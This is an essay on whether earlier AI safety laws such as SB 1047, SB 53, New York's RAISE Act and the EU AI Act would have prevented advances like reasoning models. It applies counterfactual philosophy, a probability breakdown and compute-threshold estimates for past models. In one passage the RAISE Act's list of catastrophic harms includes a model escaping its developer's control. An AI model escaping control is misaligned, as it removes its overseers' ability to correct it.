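# Would earlier AI safety laws have slowed AI progress?

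## What is being claimed, and about which laws?

AI safety regulation means binding rules on the developers of the most capable AI models, intended to prevent catastrophic harm. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, the European Union has similar provisions within its wider AI Act, and people have called for much stricter rules since 2023. Opponents often make a historical argument against such regulation, which in its simplest form is that if rule R had been in force from year Y, advance G would not exist today. An example is the claim that if California had regulated large models from 2023, nobody would have built the systems that learned to reason through mathematics problems in 2024.

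Opponents of AI safety bills made this claim as a forecast while the bills were being debated. The main fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. A coalition letter, quoted by the industry group Chamber of Progress in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, warned that the bill "could slow down progress" in a field with great promise for science and medicine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that the stifling of progress "will fail to materialize" if it passed (quoted in The Nation, 2024). The bill did not become law, so neither forecast was tested. The claim that earlier laws would have slowed progress applies the opponents' forecast to the past, which doesn't make it more certain.

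Two other objections often accompany the historical claim, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that present rules are too burdensome in money, staff time and delay. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts the burden of current proposals at about 1% of training costs. Rohit Krishnan, of the blog Strange Loop Canon, replies in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that compliance work slows the whole organisation more than one would expect from its price.

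The other claim is that even a rule that costs little to follow makes a later slowdown easier. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House, made this political prediction in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Liron Shapira hosted. Ball argued that if AI had a licensing system, businesses threatened by AI would use it as a "cudgel" against technological change.

A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. Krishnan thinks that most current proposals do not yet threaten America's position, but he still wants legislators to choose carefully because regulations are "(mainly) ratchets". Showing that a law imposes little burden would not answer that concern. The political prediction also does not support the historical claim, since a law that might have led to something worse by 2030 would not necessarily have stopped anything in 2024.

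### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most have based theirs on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies. New York's is 10²⁶ operations, which, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on SB 1047, cites an estimate of 3.14 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), about a three-hundredth of New York's threshold.

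That inclusion matters because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. The first widely known reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024. Until then, much of the progress had come from scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws premised on the link between pretraining scale and capability will lose their effect if progress continues without it. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, similarly argues in *A Moving Target* that if SB 1047 had become law, its compute thresholds would have had trouble classifying the models that followed. Like the opponents' claim, his is about a law that was never enacted, but he suggests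 that it would have missed its target, whereas they say that it would have destroyed that target.

An "advance" in the historical claim could mean a capability gain, a release or a benefit. A capability gain is an increase in what the best models can do, a release is when people outside the company can first use the model, and a benefit is whatever they then get from it. These can be months or years apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the capability existed for about seven months before the public could use it. A rule that delays releases may not affect research, and a rule that discourages hospitals from using AI may reduce the benefit without slowing improvements in the models. The claim that an advance "would not exist" is about capability, so evidence that a product reached some market late does not establish it.

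### Safety rules and bias rules

Many laws regulate AI without being AI safety regulation in this sense, including laws on privacy, copyright, deepfakes and discrimination. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 is the law most often contrasted with AI safety regulation. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) describes it as requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Alexander's summary, institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as schools, hospitals and employers, must assess each year whether the system might discriminate, tell the people affected about the AI, and let them appeal.

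SB 1047, by contrast, dealt mainly with how a developer builds a model, and with harms such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

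The two kinds of law also affect different parties. A safety law of this type imposes a roughly fixed cost on a few very rich companies. Alexander argues that Colorado's approach instead spreads worry and paperwork across small businesses and nonprofits, and so could do more to slow the use of AI. Krishnan takes Colorado as a sign that rules on models already affect applications. This is hard to accept because the Act addressed consequential uses from the start. If it discouraged adoption, that is evidence about the effects of bias rules rather than rules on models.

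### Four kinds of rule

Safety rules differ greatly in strictness, and the historical claim becomes easier to defend as the rule becomes stricter.

A disclosure rule makes developers publish or report their safety policies, tests and incidents, but gives no authority the power to block a model. California's SB 53 is the clearest example. The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* says SB 53 requires developers to maintain and publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

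Mandatory testing goes further by requiring the developer to examine the model before using or releasing it. SB 1047 included this requirement. According to Kohler, a developer would have had to assess whether a model could cause or enable a critical harm, put appropriate safeguards in place, keep the ability to shut the model down fully, and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would still have decided whether to release the model, but the attorney general could have sought damages or a court order. Testing and disclosure requirements overlap somewhat. Alexander counts dangerous-capability evaluations among the things SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask for, and a company that publishes a testing policy has in practice committed itself to testing.

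Under an approval rule, a developer must satisfy an authority or meet a required standard before training or releasing a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies such a rule to new medicines. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants an "FDA for AI", which would require companies to show independent experts that the harms are acceptably small compared with the benefits. Ball replied in their debate that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. He argued that equivalent statements are hard to write for a system that can do almost anything. The Trump administration has since reportedly planned to vet frontier models before release. A 2026 Lawfare podcast discussed these plans and the executive branch's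 lack of clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory.

A moratorium forbids a kind of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Ball objected that a statute would have to define superintelligence and would probably catch useful systems as well. Tegmark answered that no definition is needed if companies must show that their systems will not cause specified harms. As Ball pointed out, that requirement would turn the moratorium into an approval rule.

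The claim that an earlier law would have slowed AI progress is close to true by definition if the law is a moratorium, at least while the ban lasts and developers obey it. Anyone who makes the same claim about a disclosure rule has to explain how publishing a document would have stopped a research project.

### The laws and proposals that recur

Seven measures come up repeatedly. Their status is as of December 2026.

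- **March 2023, the pause letter.** The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No government did.
- **October 2023, Executive Order 14110.** President Biden used powers under the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, notes that the order contained no substantive safety mandates. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
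- **August 2024, the EU AI Act.** The Act entered into force and applies in stages. Most of it concerns risky uses of AI, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and the duties in that chapter have applied since August 2025.
- **September 2024, SB 1047.** Both houses of the California legislature had passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never bound anyone.
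- **September 2025, SB 53.** Newsom signed this narrower successor, which has been in force since January 2026.
- **December 2025, the RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened a portal where large developers must register.
- **January 2027, Illinois SB 315.** The law takes effect at the start of the year. Its duties resemble California's, with the addition of independent audits.

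Only the EU Act and SB 53 currently bind developers, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The state laws also face federal opposition. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge to obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

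Claims about what a bill would have prevented need to specify the version, because the texts changed a good deal. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have created a new state division to receive developers' certifications, and held developers to a standard of "reasonable assurance" that the legislature later softened to "reasonable care". The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks, and Salib gives its penalties as $10 million to $30 million. The final Act mainly requires published frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Some of the best-known criticism of RAISE is about the June text.

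### Who argues what

Besides Ball and Krishnan, two sceptics of early rules appear often. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, opposed the June 2025 RAISE bill because he found its terms ambiguous and its penalties badly scaled, and thought the state had little capacity to enforce it. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wants governments to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), he argues that lobbyists are most likely to get harmful rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood. Ng also supported a moratorium, but on state AI laws.

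On the other side, Alexander argues that the current bills would impose little burden, and Tegmark wants something much stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole of SB 1047 for his *Guide to SB 1047*, defended that bill clause by clause. When Newsom justified his veto partly by saying that the bill ignored smaller and possibly dangerous models, Mowshowitz replied that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. Among academic lawyers, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against the belief that a country gains security by dismantling safety oversight to win a race. Salib, also an academic lawyer, calls himself sceptical of AI regulation in general but supported RAISE because he thought a better federal law was unlikely.

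The camps are not fixed. Ball, for example, opposed SB 1047, which he called premature and a bad precedent in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), but he later supported SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that OpenAI's o1 model had a large part in his change of mind because it showed him how quickly capabilities were about to rise. He still thinks SB 53 should not have kept a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

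## How can anyone judge what a law that never existed would have done?

A counterfactual claim is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can check one directly. For example, California did not regulate large models in 2023, so nobody can observe what such regulation would have done. Some counterfactual claims are still plainly true, such as "if you had left the kettle off, the water would be cold." Philosophers have tried to explain what makes these claims true, and political scientists have written rules for making them about history. Most of this work also applies to AI laws.

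### Lewis and the nearest worlds

The philosopher David Lewis, who has most influenced modern discussion of counterfactuals, analysed them using possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out this kind of analysis, on which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, of the worlds where A happened, C holds in all those most similar to ours.

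*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) describes a way to judge whether C would have happened if A had. It works in ordinary cases, though Lewis thought it too rigid for a general theory. The procedure is to keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before A, change only what has to change for A to happen, and then work out whether C follows under the actual laws of nature. For an AI law, this means taking the companies, chips and research of (say) mid-2023 as they were, adding the statute, and reasoning forward. The "laws" here are rough regularities in how companies, courts and engineers behave, which are much less dependable than the laws of physics.

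On this account, a law would have prevented an advance only if the advance disappears in all of the nearest worlds with the law. If it disappears in only some of them, the law might have prevented it. The coalition letter against SB 1047 used the word "could", which is far easier to defend than the claim that an advance would not exist.

The answer also depends on what counts as similar. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where the button malfunctions is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered with a ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Avoiding large breaches of natural law comes first, then matching the actual course of events exactly for as long as possible, then avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance in particular facts comes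 last and counts for little or nothing. A defender of AI laws therefore can't argue that reasoning models would have arrived anyway on the ground that a world with them is more like the real one.

Some later facts would have been the same under a different law. Suppose someone offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems right that you would have won, because your betting would not have affected the coin. Several later theories build on this and hold a fact fixed only if it does not depend on what changed. World demand for chips in 2024 probably did not depend on whether California had a reporting duty. A rival's model that imitates an American one does depend on it, so nobody can assume that the rival's model would have appeared on the same date without the American one.

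Lewis also warned that counterfactuals are vague. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be right in some context, but not both in the same context. "If SB 1047 had been law in 2022" is vague in the same way. It could mean that the 2024 text was in force two years earlier, or that legislators had passed whatever bill they would have written before ChatGPT existed.

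The answer can also depend on whether we imagine different events leading up to the law. In Lewis's example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he had asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would have helped. Lewis called this back-tracking and held that we normally set it aside. Someone could similarly argue that Congress would have licensed AI in 2022 only after a disaster, and that the disaster would have slowed AI anyway. That may be true, but it concerns the effects of the disaster, and what the licence would have done remains an open question.

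### Rules for counterfactual history

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments about world politics: clarity, logical consistency, minimal change to the historical record, consistency with established theory, consistency with established statistics, and testable implications elsewhere. Levy (2015) reorganised and extended the list in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. The philosopher of history Virmajoki (2020) disputed several of the criteria in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*.

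A clear counterfactual specifies both what changes and what results. Levy points out that "if Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated" could mean that the bullet missed everyone, that it killed only his wife, or that nobody tried to kill him, and that Austria might have responded differently in each case.

AI proposals differ most sharply on the criterion of minimal change, which favors counterfactuals that require changing little else in history. The 2000 American presidential election is a good starting point for a counterfactual, since a few ballots in Florida would have changed the winner. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad one, because whatever produced it would also have changed many other things. SB 1047 does very well by this standard, because only Newsom's veto kept it from becoming law. A federal licensing law in early 2023 does badly, since Congress was nowhere near passing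 one. But SB 1047, the best candidate, comes late for the historical claim, because OpenAI had already previewed o1 when Newsom vetoed the bill. Moving the law back far enough to precede that advance would require changing more history.

Virmajoki does not accept minimal change as a universal rule. He argues that a far-fetched supposition can still reveal a cause, and that the difficulty is practical, because we may have no comparable cases to reason from. That seems right, so a 2023 licensing law is still worth thinking about, though with less confidence in the answer.

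The assumptions behind a claim about what would have happened must be consistent with one another, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster replied that the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. People on both sides of the AI debate can make the same kind of mistake. An opponent of a safety law may say both that it would have prevented an advance and that China would have made the advance first, but if China had made it, the law would not have prevented it. A defender who says that the law would have changed nothing in the laboratories has to explain how it would have made anyone safer. Better security or earlier warning of incidents are possible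 explanations, but they are also changes.

The theoretical and statistical criteria require a known regularity linking the change to the result. Checking its testable implications keeps people from inventing one to fit the case. For example, if publishing a safety framework is enough to stall research, research at the companies that SB 53 covers should have stalled since January 2026, and anyone who relies on that mechanism should be willing to check whether it did.

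Levy adds that predictions over a year or two deserve more trust than predictions over ten, because longer chains of events leave more room for something unforeseen. History can also return to its old course, through events Levy calls redirecting counterfactuals. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, said of the 1965 attack at Pleiku that preceded escalation in Vietnam: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." In AI, the equivalent would be a second laboratory working on the same idea.

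### A checklist for AI laws

Applied to AI legislation, these criteria give eight things to settle before arguing about the answer.

| Item | What to settle | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Which version of which bill | The June 2025 and final versions of New York's RAISE Act impose different duties |
| Start date | When the duties begin, as distinct from when the governor signs | A model finished before that date is usually out of reach |
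| Enforcer | Who acts, with what staff and powers | An attorney general who sues after harm differs from an office that must approve a model first |
| Jurisdiction | Which developers and which activities the law reaches | A state, a country and a bloc leave different places to go |
| Adaptation | How companies would have changed their models, schedules or locations | Companies respond to a rule before anyone enforces it |
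| Amendment | Whether legislators would have loosened, tightened or delayed the law | The text at the start may not be the text two years later |
| Voluntary practice | What companies were already doing at that date | Only the difference between the duty and existing practice is an effect of the law |
| Outcome | Whether the law prevented the advance, delayed it, made it dearer or moved it abroad | Each needs different evidence |

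The most confusion comes from treating a law's other effects on an advance as if they were prevention. An advance that moves abroad still exists. One that becomes more expensive may arrive on the same day, if the developer can afford the extra cost. Delay is harder to distinguish from prevention, because an advance that is delayed long enough will not exist by the date chosen for the comparison. The claim that an advance "would not exist today" sets that date as today, so a version that arrived nine months late, but before today, would count against it.

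### Breaking the claim into four factors

Prevention requires several things to go together. The law must cover the model. The duty must block the developer, either by legal force or by making the developer give up. There must be no lawful workaround, such as a smaller training run or a different method. And nobody else may make the advance by the date in question. The chance of prevention is the product of the four:

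P(prevented) = P(covered) × P(blocked) × P(no workaround) × P(nobody else)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. P(blocked), for example, is the chance of a block given that the law covers the model. This matters especially for the last factor, because a national law that has stopped one American laboratory has probably hindered the others too, so they are less likely to succeed than they would be without the law.

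For illustration, suppose the factors are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.04, a 4% chance of prevention. Trying other values shows how much the result depends on each factor.

| Illustrative case | Covered | Blocked | No workaround | Nobody else | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Disclosure rule with no power to block | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
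| Rule that certainly blocks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Pessimist about every step | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

Prevention is more likely than not only if the four factors average at least about 0.84 (the fourth root of one half). That is plausible only for something like a moratorium with wide reach.

The main dispute is over the second factor. Alexander and other defenders put it near zero for current laws, because nothing in them lets an official stop a training run. Krishnan replies that compliance slows the whole organisation. This is in effect an argument for a larger figure, because a company that was free to continue would still have failed to, or would have done so more slowly. Leicht's doubts about compute thresholds concern the first factor. Worrying about a race with China usually implies a low fourth factor.

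A fair objection to this kind of arithmetic is that any story becomes improbable when someone cuts it into enough steps. Levy points out that a detailed outcome at the end of a long causal chain has a fairly small probability, and this applies equally to the stories of a law's defenders and opponents. He also asks analysts to identify every path by which the change could produce the result. A safety law might have discouraged an investor or driven a key researcher to another field, even if it never blocked a model. Critics can add such paths if they give each one a probability. Two separate paths with a probability of 4% each have a combined probability of at most 8%.

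Expected delay has to be calculated separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that in the other half of the cases where the first developer is stuck, a rival makes the advance nine months later. That adds 0.04 × 9 months, or about eleven days, of expected delay. A testing duty that adds one month to every covered project adds 0.8 months, more than twice as much, if the testing is on the critical path (the chain of steps that sets the finishing date). Opponents of modest rules therefore have a stronger argument about delay than about prevention.

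### Common errors

**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In the classic demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, though for most of them it was false. Students without that sentence gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts students thought had mattered. In a further experiment, students could not properly ignore the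 outcome when Fischhoff told them to.

Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. The replication atlas in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but the practical danger is clear enough. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

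Hindsight bias favours defenders of earlier laws more than one might expect. People who know that reasoning models arrived in 2024 tend to think they were bound to arrive, and so that no law could have made much difference. The bias also helps opponents, because it makes it seem obvious which research a regulator would have ruined. The best protection is to use forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, along with their reasons.

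**Choosing advances to suit a view of the law** is harder to notice because every example may be accurate. An opponent of the law looks for an important model that was above its threshold, while a defender picks GPT-3, which was far below it. Levy calls arguments built to support what people already believe "counterfactuals of convenience". The remedy is to list the period's major advances by some independent standard before checking which ones the law would have covered.

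**Assuming the law would have stayed the same while the technology changed** produces errors in both directions. A threshold that looks absurd by 2026 might have changed in 2025, since legislators do amend laws, as New York did with the RAISE Act. But neither side can assume the amendments it expects, whether that means a defender predicting that every bad clause would have been removed in time or an opponent predicting that every change would have been stricter. Companies would have adapted too, since a limit on training compute gives developers a reason to look for methods that use less.

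A testing and disclosure law would have been more of a burden in 2022 than in 2025, because companies had smaller safety teams and fewer established tests. Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework in September 2023. Mainly it is defenders of earlier laws who overlook this difference. They may argue that such a law would have added almost no burden because the leading developers already test their models and publish safety frameworks. Under Lewis's procedure, the practices of 2025 come after the supposed change, so nobody may hold them fixed without arguing that they didn't depend on whether the law existed. They may well have depended on that, if companies adopted them partly to head off legislation.

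### The charge of anachronism

Some critics think the defenders' whole project rests on this kind of error. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of researchers for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy researchers, reviewed the March 2025 draft and attacked its case for acting before harms appear. They called such thinking "anachronistic reasoning gone wild" because it projects present knowledge into the past and imagines that somebody could have acted on it.

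The reviewer's main example is the draft's account of a missed opportunity to secure the internet. According to the draft, earlier action could have prevented the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted the early internet in 1988, and researchers had identified the weaknesses decades before. The reviewer objects that the internet protocol did not exist in 1975, and that the draft's source was a 1976 article about computer crime in general. Regulators at the time could not have known they were designing safeguards for a worldwide public network. The criticism is convincing on the dates.

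Legislators may still be able to regulate a new technology in advance. Even the Internet Governance Project accepts anticipatory action over "three or four years at most", and a 2023 law aimed at the models of 2025 would fall within that limit. The charge applies most strongly to rules that prescribe a particular technical remedy, and less to a disclosure rule, which is meant to collect information that legislators do not yet have.

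Opponents are open to the same charge. To claim that a 2023 law would have destroyed the advances of 2024, they must assume that the people writing and enforcing it would have known what we now know about those advances and the methods behind them. The review also makes its own counterfactual claim that early attempts to build security into networks would mostly have missed their target, and that central control would have protected incumbents. It supports this with one real comparison, the official OSI networking standard, which governments backed and which lost to the internet's own protocols. This is some evidence, but OSI was a rival design rather than a safety rule.

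### What better evidence would look like

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, asked how arguing from imagined cases relates to comparing actual ones. Levy treats imagined cases as an additional tool, which researchers should combine with real comparisons wherever they can find them. He says they should also use records to trace how the decision was made. He praises Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his probable advisers, the intelligence failures and public opinion, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded. The equivalent evidence for an AI law would be a developer's internal schedules and legal advice, showing which projects its managers would have dropped.

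Comparing jurisdictions is the most familiar method that uses real cases. A researcher measures how much something changed in a place that adopted a rule, then subtracts the change over the same period in a similar place that did not. This removes trends that affected both places. The method works poorly for capability gains, because a handful of companies make frontier models and sell them worldwide, so a European rule may affect a model built in California. It works better for release dates and product features, which differ between countries.

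When companies know that a law is coming, they adjust early, so a comparison of before and after misses part of the law's effect. Sudden government orders, such as the one Italy's data protection authority issued against ChatGPT in 2023, avoid this problem because companies can't adjust in advance. But a company's immediate reaction to an emergency order is weak evidence of how it would adapt to a permanent rule.

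The third approach is to compare cases that chance has separated. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Since luck largely decides whether a bullet hits, the two groups of countries should otherwise be alike, so later differences between them are good evidence of what the leader's death caused. Researchers could similarly compare companies just above and just below a compute threshold, because the companies should be similar but only those above it have duties under the law. However, developers can choose whether to cross the threshold. If many of them stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, the two groups are no longer comparable, but the cluster below the threshold would be evidence that the rule had changed what they built.

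## Which past models would the proposed rules have covered?

Coverage is the easiest to check of the four factors in the chance of prevention. Most of these laws and proposals define the models they apply to by training compute, so we can compare their thresholds with rough estimates of the compute used to train past models. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while Executive Order 14110, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use 10²⁶. A few proposals from 2023 and 2024 set much lower thresholds.

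The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, says it is difficult to define which models a rule should cover without burdening relatively benign ones or missing risky ones.

### Estimating training compute

Developers of open models usually publish enough to work out the compute. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

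training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

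OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish much less about their leading models. Outsiders, chiefly the research group Epoch AI, estimate the compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Model | Released | Training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | American threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ (calculated) | Below | Below |
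| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Above | Below |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10²³ (calculated) | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (calculated) | Above | Below |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | Below | Below |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | Above | Above |
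| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | Above | Above |

It is fairly certain that GPT-4 was below 10²⁶ and Grok 3 was above it. GPT-4 would have needed five times its estimated compute to reach 10²⁶, and the estimate for Grok 3 would have to be nearly five times too high for that model to fall below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a smaller margin, but Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that it was not a 10²⁶ model. The least certain entry is GPT-4's place above the EU threshold, which would be wrong if the compute estimate were more than about twice the true figure.

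No published figure confirms which thresholds o1 crossed, which is unfortunate because the claim that earlier laws would have slowed AI progress is most often about o1. OpenAI probably trained it from a model of roughly GPT-4's generation, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American one. This is an inference from the models OpenAI had at the time.

No published estimate puts any language model released before 2025 above 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A rule with that threshold, in force from 2023, would therefore not have covered GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and probably not o1. The executive order came closest to covering a model, xAI's Grok 3. President Trump rescinded the order about four weeks before Grok 3's release, so xAI must have done much of the training while it was in force. The order also applied to computing clusters above a certain size, which *Governing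 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* gives as a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that xAI used.

The EU's threshold would have covered GPT-4 from the beginning. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the table doesn't show whether EU rules would have covered DeepSeek-R1.

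### SB 1047's changing coverage clause

SB 1047 is harder to apply to past models because its definition of a covered model changed while the legislature was considering it. The version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it could be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the performance test was meant to account for algorithmic improvements, which let developers get the same performance from less compute.

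The final text, from August 2024, covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It had no performance test.

The best-known argument about coverage concerned the earlier wording. In May 2024, Mowshowitz wrote in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the threshold would exclude every model then released, including GPT-4, Claude Opus and the current versions of Gemini. He was unsure only about Meta's forthcoming Llama 3 model with about 400 billion parameters, which he said "may or may not hit it". That model ended up at less than half the threshold. He expected the bill to matter only to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and possibly Meta.

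Mowshowitz had made an earlier version of this argument on his blog in February, and Ball had answered it in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. Ball worried that in the coming years, cheaper compute and better training methods would let start-ups and open-model developers meet the performance test. Open models that matched GPT-3.5 were already common, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop at GPT-4. He did not claim that the bill covered existing models. He also objected to Mowshowitz naming the French company Mistral, along with Meta, as a developer the bill might one day affect. Mistral was less than a year old and, he thought, almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

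Ball was right about open models, since Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both reached roughly GPT-4's level before the end of 2024. However, GPT-4 was below the threshold, so matching it would not have brought a model under the bill. The standard was the performance that 10²⁶ operations of training could achieve in 2024. Apparently nobody released a model trained with that much computation that year, so officials would have had to compare new models with one they could not test.

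Mowshowitz sometimes read the clause as referring to the state of the art in 2024, which can at least be observed. On that reading, o1 was the standard at the end of the year. DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched it on mathematics and programming a few weeks later, with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. The original clause might therefore well have covered R1 and similar models from small American companies, but the final clause clearly would not have. The criticism that SB 1047 would have covered start-ups is therefore reasonable for the February text but weak for the version Newsom vetoed.

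The treatment of modified models mattered almost as much. In the early versions, a developer who started from somebody else's model had no duties at all. Mowshowitz pointed out that these versions set no limit on the additional training, so a company could make a weak model far more capable and still have no duties. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is this kind of additional training. He proposed treating the result as a new model once the extra training used 25% of the original compute or 10²⁶ operations, whichever was lower. Under the final text, fine-tuning a covered model produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That rule did not apply to fine-tuning a model that the bill did not cover.

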